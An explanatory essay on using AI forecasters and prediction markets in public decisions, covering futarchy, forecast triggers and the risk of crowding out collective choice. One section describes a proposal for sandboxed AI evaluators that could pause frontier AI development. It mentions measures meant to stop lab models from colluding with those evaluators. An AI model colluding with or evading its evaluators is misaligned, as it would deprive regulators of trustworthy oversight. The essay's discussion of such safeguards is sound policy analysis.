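# Would governing by AI forecasts crowd out collective choice?

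## Forecasts, decisions and what crowding out would mean

Governing by forecast means giving forecasts, stated as probabilities, an official role in public decisions. The role may be small, as when a council reads a forecast before it votes, or large, as when a rule requires the council to adopt whichever option a betting market favours. The idea is decades old, but until recently good forecasts on most public questions were too expensive and too slow to produce for anyone to govern by them.

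AI forecasters have made forecasts faster and cheaper to get. An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and a research procedure, that produces forecasts on request. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a system from the company FutureSearch that was asked whether respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. The system sent sub-agents to search the web, cited 212 sources and returned a probability of 7% after five minutes, for $8. A competing system put the chance at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, meaning a person with a measured record among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, put it at 5 to 10%. The blog's author, Scott Alexander (2026), writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. The Forecasting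 Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters on ordinary questions about political events and economic statistics.

Some people want to tie decisions to forecasts of this kind. Alexander hopes to bring them into AI policy and grant-making. The economist Robin Hanson's *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013) went much further and proposed futarchy, under which voters or their representatives define a measure of welfare and betting markets choose the policies. Small versions already exist. The investment firm Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* counted $50.5 million under the control of such markets in October 2026, across 22 blockchain organisations (online groups that manage shared funds through software). The worry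 is that a community that relied on forecasts to make decisions would gradually stop choosing its own future.

### Probabilities, scores and prices

Suppose a town council must decide whether to charge cars £5 to enter the centre on weekdays. People who live in the centre want cleaner air. Shopkeepers fear losing trade, and some early-shift workers drive in because no bus runs at that hour. A consultant assures the council that the charge will cut traffic, but this is too vague to be much use because it doesn't specify how large the cut will be or when it will happen. A forecast, in the strict sense, is a stated probability or estimate for a future event, which people can later check. An example is "There is a 70% chance that, a year after the charge begins, at least 15% fewer cars will enter the centre than today."

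No single outcome can show whether 70% was the right number. If traffic falls by only 5%, the forecaster can fairly say that events with a 30% chance do happen. Evaluators therefore score forecasters over many questions, most often with the Brier score. For each question, they square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), then average the results. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if traffic falls as described and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who says 95% and is wrong scores about 0.90, while one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

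It also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when f = p, and the second depends only on how uncertain the event is, not on the report. A forecaster who believes 70% therefore has an expected score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and a worse score of 0.30 for reporting 100%. Some other scoring rules lack this property. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the example of a rule that awards forecasters the probability they assigned to whatever happened. Under that rule the best strategy is always to report 0% or 100%, which would give a council false certainty on every question.

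Because squared units are hard to read, the Forecasting Research Institute now publishes a Brier Index, equal to (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that superforecasters and the best AI systems both scored just under 69 in October 2026, and judges that level to be much better than guesswork and much worse than omniscience. Scores depend on how hard the questions were, so two scores are comparable only if the questions were the same or someone has adjusted for the difference.

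Prediction markets are another source of forecasts. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on a future event. If a contract pays $1 when the event happens and nothing otherwise, a trader who thinks the event 80% likely will buy at 70 cents. Such purchases push the price up until it roughly reflects what traders believe. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) point out in *Prediction Markets* that reading the price as a probability assumes that traders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average winnings and would not pay extra for insurance against the event. They think this assumption is reasonable when the stakes are small.

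Their main illustration began in July 2003, when the American defence research agency DARPA dropped a plan for a market in geopolitical events after critics attacked it as "terrorism futures". An offshore betting exchange then listed a contract on whether Admiral John Poindexter, a DARPA official, would leave by the end of August. Early prices implied a 40% chance. The price rose to around 80 within minutes of the first reports of an impending resignation, drifted back toward 50 during the month, and closed at 96 on the day Poindexter named a departure date of August 29. Contracts can also track quantities. If a contract pays a dollar for every percentage point of some total, its price gives the average figure that traders expect.

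The council most wants to know what will happen *if* it introduces the charge. A conditional forecast, written P(outcome | decision), is a forecast of an outcome given that some event or decision occurs. *Futarchy*, Hanson's outline of the proposal, describes how markets can produce one through bets that the organisers call off if the condition fails. Suppose a contract pays $1 if traffic falls by at least 15%, with a full refund if the council rejects the charge. If the council adopts the charge, a trader who paid q for the contract gains 1 − q if traffic falls by that much and loses q if it doesn't. If the council rejects the charge, the trader breaks even. The bet is fair when q equals P(charge and fall) divided by P(charge), which is P(fall | charge). With an AI forecaster, the council can skip the bets and ask for two forecasts, one with the charge and one without.

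A conditional forecast can still mislead. The council might be more likely to adopt the charge in a year when a large new employer is about to add traffic. Traffic would then tend to be heavy after adoption even if the charge reduced it. Councillors need a causal forecast, which predicts what adopting the charge would bring about. The refundable contract gives them a conditional forecast, which predicts what tends to accompany adoption.

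### How much authority a forecast can have

In the mildest arrangement, the forecast informs the council. Members learn that the chance of a 15% fall in traffic is 70% with the charge and 10% without it, and that the chance of a serious drop in shop takings is 40% with it and 25% without. They hear from residents, argue and vote. They may believe all these numbers and still reject the charge because they care more about the early-shift workers than about the traffic. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a similar exercise. The Swift Centre provided forecasts for five AI-related scenarios, and entrants used them to write short policy papers for a named political leader. Each paper set out options and a recommendation, which the leader would have been free to ignore.

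A forecast has more authority when it triggers an action. The council could pass a rule that the charge applies in any week for which the forecast probability of illegal air pollution exceeds 30%. This is a forecast trigger, a rule that starts a public action when a forecast probability crosses a fixed threshold. Nobody votes on the particular week, because councillors have already chosen which event matters, whose forecast counts, where the threshold lies and what happens when it is crossed. Choosing the threshold involves a value judgement, even though the number looks technical. If a week of charging would reliably prevent the pollution, it is worthwhile when the probability of pollution times the harm of a polluted week exceeds the harm of charging. A threshold of 30% therefore suits people who think a week of charging does 30% as much harm as a polluted week. Parents of asthmatic children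 might think pollution is relatively worse and prefer a threshold of 10%.

In the most extreme case, the forecast determines the decision. The council first adopts a welfare measure, say a number from 0 to 100 that combines air quality, journey times and shop takings. It then opens a decision market, a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each option, whose prices determine the choice. Traders in one market bet on what the measure will be in two years with the charge, and traders in the other bet on what it will be without it. If the prices settle at 62 with the charge and 58 without it, the charge goes ahead and everyone in the other market gets a refund. The town could instead take both numbers from an AI forecaster. Either way, councillors choose the measure but do not vote on the charge.

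These arrangements describe formal authority, but the forecasts' actual influence on decisions can differ. A council with full power to reject a forecast may never do so if its members fear having to explain, after a bad year, why they ignored it. Another council may be bound by a trigger but suspend it whenever the result is unpopular.

### What forecasts could crowd out

A collective choice is a decision that members of a group make together, by voting, representation or agreement, and can revise. The council's vote on the charge is one, even though most residents take no direct part in it. Being able to revise the decision matters because a rule that can never be repealed lets one generation of voters choose for all the later ones. If the town votes for a pollution trigger and can repeal it at next month's meeting, it has delegated a task.

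Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons and may change their aims as well as their beliefs. A shopkeeper might arrive at a public hearing wanting only to protect the shop's takings, hear a night nurse describe driving to work, and leave in favour of a charge with an exemption for shift workers. The shopkeeper's aims would have changed even though no forecast of takings had, and the council would have a new option that nobody had asked a forecaster about.

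Crowding out is a loss of collective choice caused by reliance on forecasts. People who worry about it may have quite different losses in mind.

One form of crowding out is the loss of the decision itself. If a decision market makes the final decision, this is clear from the rules. If the council still votes, the evidence has to come from how it behaves. A high rate of agreement with the forecasts proves little, because sensible councillors and good forecasts will often favour the same option. Better evidence comes from cases in which most members leaned against the charge before they saw the forecast. If they almost always switch, and can give no reason except the number, the vote has become a formality. Regular departures from the forecast, with reasons on the record, would be evidence against crowding out.

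The town could also lose control over its aims. The council may go on voting, but on a question that somebody else has framed. Shop takings are easy to forecast and check, but it is harder to forecast or check whether the square feels like it belongs to the people who live round it, or whether the charge is fair to the nurse. One could look for this loss by comparing the minutes of council debates from before and after the forecasts came into use, to see whether aims that nobody can score had dropped out of the argument. It would also be evidence if residents changed their minds about what mattered but the welfare measure stayed the same, or if the people who ran the market had more say over the measure's wording than the voters did.

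Loss of participation is a separate effect, since residents can stop turning up even while a council keeps its vote and its aims. Signs of it would include falling attendance at hearings, fewer written objections and lower turnout at local elections, provided that similar towns without the forecasts saw no such fall. It would also matter who had left, because a market might draw in new people who were mostly traders with money to stake and no connection to the town. However, Harford cites work by the psychologists Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. He compares buying a forecast to having a language model write an essay, where the result may be excellent but the person who ordered it has missed the thinking. A town might end up with more participation than it began with if it asked residents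 to forecast the effects of the charge, but probably not if it just paid $8 for the answer.

Each of these tests should compare AI forecasting with how decisions are actually made now. Many councils already adopt whatever their traffic engineers recommend. This is a mild form of technocracy, in which experts or technical procedures settle questions that citizens or their representatives could settle. If such a council replaced its engineers with an AI forecaster, residents would be under a new authority but would not lose a choice they used to make.

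### Three positions

Under Hanson's proposal, voters would say what they want, speculators' forecasts would determine how to pursue it, and elected representatives would oversee the measurement of whether voters got it. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson proposed changing how democracy gathers information but not how it settles values.

Others would use forecasts as advice, much as Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that describes the likely results of electing each presidential candidate and leaves the voter to judge which is better. Those who decide could still go against the forecasts and would be accountable for the outcome.

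Critics such as Carissa Véliz, whom Harford quotes, see prediction as a form of power, because the surest way to know where people will be tomorrow is to put them there. On this view, a community should not let forecasts replace its choices and should keep its future open to debate and voting.

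## The case for letting forecasts decide

The fullest argument for letting forecasts determine policy is Hanson's case for futarchy. It rests on the assumptions that democracies fail mostly because they don't gather enough of the information people already have, that speculative markets gather information better than any other general institution, and that people can tell afterward whether a nation has been rich and happy or poor and miserable.

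### Why Hanson distrusts votes on policy

Hanson counts a policy as bad if it hurts most voters. He blames a failure of information when voters would have rejected such a policy had they known its effects, and somebody did know or could have found out. He cites research in which only 29% of American adults could name their member of Congress. Studies of voting suggest that people don't vote very selfishly. They think about the wider effects of policy, so voters who misunderstand import quotas can help to bring them in. If people instead voted out any government under which their own lives went worse than expected, politicians would have good reason to find out which policies work, and voters' ignorance might do less harm.

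Hanson argues that expert advice has not solved the problem. Policy on tariffs and immigration is often closer to public opinion than to what experts recommend, and when governments hire academics, it is often to justify a decision they have already made. Putting experts in charge would be no better. His short manifesto, *Futarchy*, warns that they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the people who knew most. A market has no appointed experts. People who know little either realise this and stay out, or lose money until they stop. This is the reasoning behind Hanson's slogan, "vote on values, but bet on beliefs".

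The diagnosis is open to dispute. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, political scientists whom Hanson quotes, concluded that on most domestic matters the public can form roughly the opinions it would hold if fully informed. Hanson also treats the large differences in growth between countries as a sign that bad policy is common and costly, though he acknowledges that they have other causes too. But his argument depends only on the weaker, plausible claim that useful knowledge about policy often exists and fails to reach the people who decide.

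Hanson made the proposal public in 2000 and revised it several times before the *Journal of Political Philosophy* published it in 2013. Meanwhile, he helped design the Policy Analysis Market, a DARPA project that critics attacked as "terrorism futures". It would have estimated trends in the Middle East conditional on American policy choices. In 2014, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explained futarchy to a new audience on the Ethereum Foundation's blog. Hanson noted on his own blog, Overcoming Bias, that the paper was getting more attention as people discussed using futarchy to run blockchain organisations.

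### The car charge under futarchy

Suppose the town uses the decision market described earlier to decide whether to adopt the £5 charge. Traders can buy charge contracts or no-charge contracts. Contracts for the option the town chooses pay one cent for every point on the welfare index two years from now, and trades in the other market are refunded.

A bus driver who has watched the morning queues for years thinks the index would reach 66 with the charge, so she buys charge contracts at 61 cents. If the charge comes in, she makes 5 cents on each contract if the index reaches 66 and loses 6 cents if it reaches only 55. If the charge doesn't come in, she gets a refund, so she only needs to predict what would happen with it. Trading settles at 62 cents with the charge and 58 cents without it, so the charge becomes law without a vote.

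Hanson requires the price to be "clearly" higher because prices always fluctuate a little. In one version of his rule, the gap must be at least twice the bid-ask spread (the difference between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest a seller will accept) in each of two consecutive weeks. If the spread in both markets is one cent, a gap of four cents is enough. Prices of 62 and 61 cents would be too close, so the town would keep letting cars in free.

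The town could get the same numbers without refunds. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes a version from Buterin in which people bet on which option the town will choose. They can also buy a contract for each option that pays according to the index if the town chooses that option, and nothing otherwise. Each contract is worth the probability of its option times the expected index if the town chooses it. If traders put the chance of the charge at 60%, its contract should trade at 0.6 × 62 = 37.2 cents and the other option's at 0.4 × 58 = 23.2 cents. Dividing each price by its option's probability gives the original 62 and 58.

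Two years is a long time for traders to leave money in a bet, so Hanson suggests paying winners in shares of a stock index fund or in inflation-indexed bonds. That way, traders earn an ordinary return while they wait.

The councillors could start with a crude index. Anyone who wanted to amend it would point to a choice that the current index gets wrong and a new one would get right. Opponents would look for choices that the new one gets wrong, and the councillors would decide which mistakes to accept. To make the figures harder to rig, several agencies could collect them separately, with the median as the official number. The agencies would also keep publishing each old version of the index while bets on it remained open, so councillors could change the town's aims without cheating the traders.

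Anybody could propose a policy by paying a fee, as Hanson explained in BBC Focus (2009). His example for a national government is $100,000, repaid tenfold if the policy passes. The fee discourages frivolous proposals, since each one takes up the attention of everyone it might affect. Anybody could also trade, though the rules could cap how much money each person put in. Courts would interpret ambiguous proposals and strike down any that violated a bill of rights. They would also reject an index that contained a disguised policy, such as a large bonus for building a particular road.

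The effect of one town's traffic would be too small to show up in a market on national welfare. Hanson would deal with this by nesting the rules, so that a national market could approve a general policy under which towns use local indexes to decide on traffic charges, much as a statute today creates an agency that then makes its own regulations.

He also adds a veto in case the index itself is wrong. Suppose the councillors forgot about disabled drivers who can't switch to the bus. A trader who expects them to correct this could bet on the index as they will define it a year from now. If traders in that market clearly expect the charge to lower that later index, the veto blocks the charge.

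In Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (2023), Hanson proposes starting with companies before governments. His first example is a company deciding whether to fire its chief executive. The share price measures success, and traders buy and sell shares in two markets, one where trades count only if the chief executive leaves and one where they count only if the chief executive stays. A central bank might try the method later. Its measure could be growth minus unemployment and inflation, added up over the next forty quarters, and three markets could open each week, one each for raising, lowering and holding interest rates.

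Hanson compares his approach to that of an engineer, who is willing to work on an idea with a 5% chance of success if success would return thirty times the cost of trying. The expected payoff is then 1.5 times the cost. That supports running the trials he asks for, but it is a poor reason to rewrite a constitution straight away.

### Money, measures and rights

One objection Hanson raises against his own scheme is that the rich would have more say. He answers that traders who bet heavily without knowing more than others lose their money. Suppose the owner of a car park wants to stop the charge and sells charge contracts until the price falls from 62 cents to 55. Anyone who still thinks the contracts are worth 62 cents now has a reason to buy, and their purchases push the price back up. Hanson adds that rich and selfish traders could easily approve policies that hurt the rich, because each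 of them has little influence over policy and a great deal over their own winnings.

This works less well if the owner succeeds. When the price stays at 55, the charge fails and the exchange refunds all bets, including the owner's. The owner has lost only the use of the money for a while, and the people who bet against the owner have earned nothing for being right. Hanson concedes a version of this point, that traders gain little by backing proposals that are unlikely to pass, but replies that every known political system has a similar problem.

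A badly chosen index could do harm even with honest traders, because they would approve whatever raised it, whether or not life in the town got better. Schools that pay teachers by test results have this problem when teachers neglect whatever the tests leave out. Hanson thinks the comparison fails because traders mind noisy measures much less than teachers do. Schools have reason to leave out very noisy measures because teachers dislike having their pay depend on them, but the index can include rough measures of things that are hard to count, such as independent commissions' rankings of the beauty and comfort of city centres. This would help with goods that are hard to measure, but not where councillors disagree about what is good. Agreeing on a single welfare measure may be the hardest part of the scheme.

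Some people object that certain things should never be traded off against other goals. Hanson would give violations of basic rights a large negative weight in the index and might also let courts throw out policies that breach them. The courts would give much stronger protection, because they could reject a policy whatever its benefits, while a big enough gain in journey times could outweigh a violation in the index. Other people would rather appeal to higher motives than money. Hanson replies that a reward has to be something that most people value and that organisers can hand out in measured amounts. Only some form of money seems to qualify, though play money might work if enough people cared about bragging rights.

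One of the objections leads Hanson to give prices more authority. If a council uses prices only as advice, they can be misleading, because traders have to allow for what the council's choice would reveal about facts the traders don't know. Hanson argues that this distortion goes away if well-informed insiders trade too, or if the prices directly determine the decision at a known time. If he is right, a council that treats prices only as advice may get worse prices.

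### An argument from legitimacy

Hanson argues that letting forecasts decide would produce better policy. The Tony Blair Institute's *A Prediction (Worth Testing)* (2022) adds an argument about trust. It cites a Cambridge report that found 58% of people in democracies were dissatisfied with their democratic institutions in 2020, up 10 percentage points since 1995. In the United States the figure was 55%, up 30 points. Voters today choose a leader's values and beliefs about what works as a package. Like Hanson, the paper proposes separating the two.

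One of its examples is an Ontario school board with $10 million to spend on raising literacy scores by half a standard deviation. The board has three options: daily tutoring for the weakest pupils, weekly tutoring for everyone, or paying pupils for their results. It opens a conditional market for each over the summer and commits to the option with the highest price. If tutoring the weakest pupils has the highest price, at 70 cents, the board funds it and cancels all bets on the other two. If every price is below 20 cents, the board can cancel all the bets and reconsider.

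The board would still choose the goal and the shortlist, and it would have a public reason for its decision. But the Tony Blair Institute gives no evidence that people would find this more legitimate. The survey figures show dissatisfaction but not its cause, and a parent whose child lost out on tutoring because of a betting price might trust the board less. The paper concludes only that governments should experiment and that there probably isn't one answer.

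### What capable AI adds

Markets with few traders have long been a weakness of this approach, because their prices are noisy and a single odd bet can move them. Hanson thinks this problem goes away when a market controls something important, because anyone with an interest in the outcome will trade and speculators will trade against them, though small decisions don't attract as much money.

Buterin thinks AI could make small markets work. In the essay that Marginal Revolution quotes, he points out that a sophisticated trader won't do a detailed analysis for a few hundred dollars of profit, and that most questions attract too few naive traders for the skilled ones to win money from. AI traders could do the analysis for very little money, and he expects them to produce reasonably good information even in markets with $10 of trading. He imagines millions of tiny markets on decisions that matter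 little individually. If an AI forecast costs $8, as FutureSearch's did, a trader who expects to make $20 by correcting a price in the car-charge market has reason to buy one.

Somebody still has to supply the winnings. The town could subsidise an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell, and loses money on average to people who know more than the price reflects. In Clearer Thinking, Hanson describes this as a way for an organisation to pay for information it needs. The subsidy can be smaller when analysis is cheap. A $50 subsidy will not attract a consultant who would want $2,000 to study the charge, but it might attract several AI systems. Their trades would be worth most if the systems knew different things or reasoned differently, since ten copies of the same model with the same search results would add little to one.

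If the town took both numbers straight from an AI forecaster, it would not need refunds or market makers, and there would be no price for the car-park owner to try to move. It could also ask about events nobody wants to bet on, and repeat the forecast every day. But it would lose the incentive Hanson valued in markets, where the bus driver could make money by correcting a price. Nobody would pay her to correct the AI forecaster, and what she knows about the morning queues may not be written down anywhere a language model could find it.

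### A forecast that pauses AI development

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, by the economist Jason Abaluck (2026), proposes giving AI forecasts this kind of authority over the companies that build AI. Forecasts would trigger a pause in development before a disaster happens. Many existing proposals call for safeguards once a model has shown a dangerous ability. Abaluck worries that this may be too late, or that a model may become dangerous in a way that nobody was measuring.

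Under Abaluck's scheme, a government agency or an outside body develops forecasting models, which he calls evaluators. The evaluators can read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI lab but can't change anything. They run in secure environments with no outgoing network connection, and they send out only probabilities and, for the regulator, sealed explanations. To make it harder for the labs' models to collude with the evaluators, the agency uses evaluators from different sources and doesn't tell the labs which ones it has chosen.

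Each evaluator then estimates the chance of particular disasters within one, three, six and twelve months if research and development continue as planned. Abaluck wants the questions to be as precise as betting contracts. The condition in his worked example is that OpenAI gives developers general access to a model called GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The outcome is that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 1, 2029, and that access to GPT-7 was a necessary or substantial cause.

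The agency combines the forecasts into a headline risk estimate. If that estimate crosses a threshold, the most natural response, in Abaluck's view, is to pause development of the most advanced models while people carry out an extensive audit. During the pause, the evaluators instead forecast the danger of resuming work. Development restarts once that forecast has fallen for a fixed period. Without such a rule, a pause could drag on because no official wanted the blame for ending it, or end early because a minister was impatient.

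Nobody can check an evaluator's record on catastrophes, since they are rare or have never happened. Abaluck would instead test evaluators on more frequent events, such as new models' release dates, their scores on future benchmarks and minor security incidents, and compare their forecasts with those of humans. Until AI matched superforecasters, he would use superforecasters as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's finding of parity on ordinary questions makes his proposal look more practical than when he wrote it. However, a good record on release dates is only weak evidence of skill at predicting engineered pandemics.

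Abaluck says that a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action and that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown, but he calls for a separate analysis to set the threshold. He also wants regulators to decide in advance how to combine different risks, and mentions taking the largest one only as an example. If evaluators put three unrelated disasters at 4% each, the largest risk is 4%, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. With a threshold of 10%, the labs would continue if the rule used the largest risk and stop if it used the chance of at least one disaster.

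Abaluck also admits that regulators would ideally know how much each possible response would change the risk. His evaluators estimate the danger of carrying on as planned, so their estimates can show that some action is necessary but not which action to take.

### Who would lose a choice

People who would let forecasts decide answer the worry about crowding out by saying that voters would keep control of the aims. The town's residents would elect the councillors who write the index and could vote them out if they wrote it badly. A legislature could set Abaluck's threshold and repeal the whole scheme. Voters would give up their say over means, but supporters think they have little of it now. A resident has one vote among thousands, casts it for a councillor with opinions on dozens of subjects, and may then find that the council follows its traffic engineers.

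Futarchy might give some people a new way to be heard. Hanson imagines a junior employee who thinks the chief executive should go and can act on that view by trading anonymously, without risking the job. In the town, a night nurse who knew how many of her colleagues would stop driving to work could bet on it without having to persuade any councillors. But she would need money to spare, and her bet would count only as evidence about the index, so she couldn't use it to object that the charge was unfair to her.

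The reply is harder to accept given Hanson's own complaint that policy on tariffs and immigration often follows public opinion when experts advise otherwise. If he is right, voters do have some control over means, and futarchy would take it away. The best defence is that this control does them little good. If people vote for import quotas to make their neighbours better off, and the quotas make their neighbours poorer, they have not achieved their aim by winning the vote.

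That is persuasive when people care about a policy only for its effects. But a resident may think it wrong to charge people for driving into their own town, whatever happens to the traffic. Hanson allows for this by letting his measure of welfare count some actions as good or bad in themselves. The councillors would then have to decide how many points to take off the index for charging drivers. With prices of 62 and 58, taking off more than four would defeat the charge, so they would in effect be voting on it again.

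## The case for forecasts as advice

People who want forecasts used as advice share Hanson's worry about ignorance, but they would leave a decision like the car charge to the council. They think its members should learn as much as they can about what the charge would do, then decide and answer for the result.

Juliette Kayyem, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security who works on disaster management, took this view at a conference in June 2026. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), she wants prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with a human exercising judgment and taking responsibility before anyone acts.

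### Separating facts from aims

A shopkeeper and a resident who argue about the £5 charge may expect different results or want different things, and in a public meeting it is hard to tell which. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, argue that high-stakes policy debates often rest on clashing predictions, and that these predictions survive because they are vague. "Might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on the context. If the event doesn't happen, the person who predicted it can say that it nearly did or eventually will.

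The first step is therefore to ask both sides for checkable predictions. The shopkeeper who says the charge will ruin trade has to estimate the chance of a serious drop in takings within a year, with and without the charge. The next step is to compare these estimates with those of forecasters who have a good record. Any remaining disagreement should mostly be about aims.

In the earlier example, the charge raised the chance of a 15% fall in traffic from 10% to 70%, and the chance of a serious drop in shop takings from 25% to 40%. Suppose a councillor cares only about these two outcomes, and let T be how good the fall in traffic would be and S how bad the drop in takings would be. The councillor should support the charge if 0.60 × T is greater than 0.15 × S, that is, if S is less than four times T.

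Suppose the shopkeeper sits on the council and had expected the charge to add only 20 percentage points to the chance of less traffic and 60 to the chance of a drop in takings. She should then support the charge only if S is less than a third of T. If she thinks the drop in takings would be twice as bad as the fall in traffic would be good, she should oppose the charge based on her own predictions but support it based on the forecasters'. A colleague who thinks it would be five times as bad should oppose the charge either way, but if they both accept the forecasts, they can argue about how much the shops matter.

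The separation is never complete, because somebody chose to ask about traffic and revenue and nobody asked about the early-shift workers. It also works only if the forecasts describe the effects of the charge itself. But it can help even when people disagree bitterly. Tetlock and colleagues describe a dispute among psychologists over unconscious racial bias. Expert witnesses in American courts have argued that this bias is so widespread and powerful that organisations can hardly obey equal-opportunity law unless managers must meet numerical goals. Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell proposed that the opposing camps agree on tests and state in advance how large an effect they expect. The results could show whether managers stay biased when they are held accountable in other ways, but would not settle whether numerical goals are fair.

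Supporters also expect forecasts to make councils more accountable. Suppose the council adopts the charge and traffic falls by only 5%. Without a forecast, its opponents can say that the failure was obvious all along. If the council published the 70% forecast before it voted, residents can see that the gamble was reasonable. After 20 decisions with forecasts of 70%, they can also check whether the predicted result occurred roughly 14 times. A council that went against a forecast would have to say whether it doubted it or cared more about something else.

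Kayyem wants people to judge disaster officials by the harm they avoid. In her example, 4,000 deaths count as a success if the alternative was 100,000. That standard depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and an estimate made before the disaster is harder to distort than one made afterwards. Tetlock said at the same conference that people often predict badly and then feel very confident in the explanations they construct after the event.

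### Official attempts

The Policy Analysis Market, a DARPA project Hanson helped design, would have provided forecasts only as advice. It began in 2001 from an idea by Net Exchange, a research firm. The designers planned for about 10,000 users, who would trade contracts on the politics of Middle Eastern countries, the welfare of the United States and specific events of immediate concern. Traders could also have combined events in one contract, and officials could have used the prices to forecast what would happen if a given event occurred.

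On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project at a press conference. Its website showed sample screens faintly behind the text, and their examples included the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. According to Hanson, the examples took up less than 2% of two screens. Wyden called the idea of a federal betting parlour on atrocities grotesque, and Dorgan called it "useless, offensive and unbelievably stupid". The Defense Department replied that markets are good at gathering scattered information and often do better than experts, but it cancelled the project within a day. Net Exchange later planned a private version without contracts on violence.

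The senators were outraged that people could bet on murder. They were not defending their right to make decisions, since no official would have had to obey a price in this market. An AI forecaster avoids this problem because it can estimate the chance of a coup without anyone betting on one. The episode also shows that elected politicians can reject a forecasting system even when it only gives advice, though here they did so before anyone knew whether it worked.

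By 2010, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, had set up classified prediction markets where employees with access to top-secret information could bet on future events. In 2011 it launched a public forecasting tournament. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, written partly by members of the winning team, describes how IARPA funded five university groups to forecast hundreds of outcomes of the kind analysts worry about, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea and the effects of the Syrian civil war on other countries.

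The Good Judgment Project won, using volunteer forecasters from around the world. It randomly assigned them to different conditions to find out what improved their forecasts. Training, teamwork and statistical methods for combining forecasts all helped, and Tetlock and colleagues report that the best combined forecasts beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. Each year the project also put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams, and their advantage lasted. In 2017 IARPA began a second contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which three research groups tried to combine human judgment with machine models. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes the competition's two seasons as randomised controlled trials.

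These contests showed that a government could get careful probabilities on questions its analysts usually answered in words. Getting people in power to use them was harder. Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, set up its own forecasting operation and later disbanded it.

### Why officials make little use of forecasts

One explanation is that forecasts threaten people's status. Tetlock told the Harvard conference that prominent experts have little reason to give numbers, because at best they tie with everybody else and more often they lose standing by being wrong. When he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts for a study published in 2005, he had to promise them anonymity before they would cooperate. A minister has even more to lose, since the opposition would be eager to publish the scores.

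Ministers may also have sensible reasons for caution. A forecaster's average score over 200 questions is limited reassurance to a minister who has to make one decision about a possible war. Governments often need answers to questions that forecasters don't address in public, because those questions are specific, complicated and sometimes secret.

A deeper problem is that an ordinary forecast estimates whether something will happen, but doesn't identify what to do about it. If the councillors learn that there is a 60% chance of illegal air pollution next winter, they still don't know whether to charge drivers, run more buses or ban wood stoves. Somebody has to decide which problems deserve attention, then think of options, before a forecaster can compare them. An official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to recommend something needs help with all of this.

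Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, said during the pandemic that some of the most useful material he received was general explanation of what was going on, not forecasting, according to Michael Story, a forecaster who spent time in Downing Street. An official who understands how a virus spreads can think of new ways to stop it, which is much harder with only a probability for next month's cases. As a remedy, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, suggested at the Harvard conference that forecasting researchers, who often start with the academic literature, should start with questions policymakers care about.

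AI should make this easier. An official can now ask about a particular town or trade agreement, follow up with another question and get an explanation with each number. Alexander notes that several companies already offer conditional forecasts, which are closer to what a decision requires, but the experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters. He also finds politicians hard to persuade. Cheap forecasts do little to ease the minister's fear of a public score, and could increase it if anyone with $8 can check the minister's claims against an AI forecaster.

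### What people learn by forecasting

Council members can also make forecasts together, rather than only receive them, and the main evidence for this comes from research on political polarisation. In 2014, Tetlock and colleagues only suspected that forecasting tournaments would make people more moderate. They reasoned that people who expect to be proved wrong in public will make more careful claims and be more critical of their own arguments.

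Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes (2018), in *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization*, tested whether participants would become more moderate in their own politics and in the views they attributed to the other side. According to a summary by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, people who actively forecast events in American domestic politics and policy over a two-year tournament had less polarised policy preferences than people who did not. They also described their own politics as more moderate and attributed more moderate views to their opponents. *Research summary prediction polling* gives the researchers' suggested explanation, that two years of uncertain questions and quick feedback made people less confident in general.

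That would be a valuable effect in a divided town. But if moderate people were more likely to keep forecasting for two years, that would explain part of the difference. Policy preferences are also only one part of polarisation, since two people can come closer to agreeing on tax and still despise each other.

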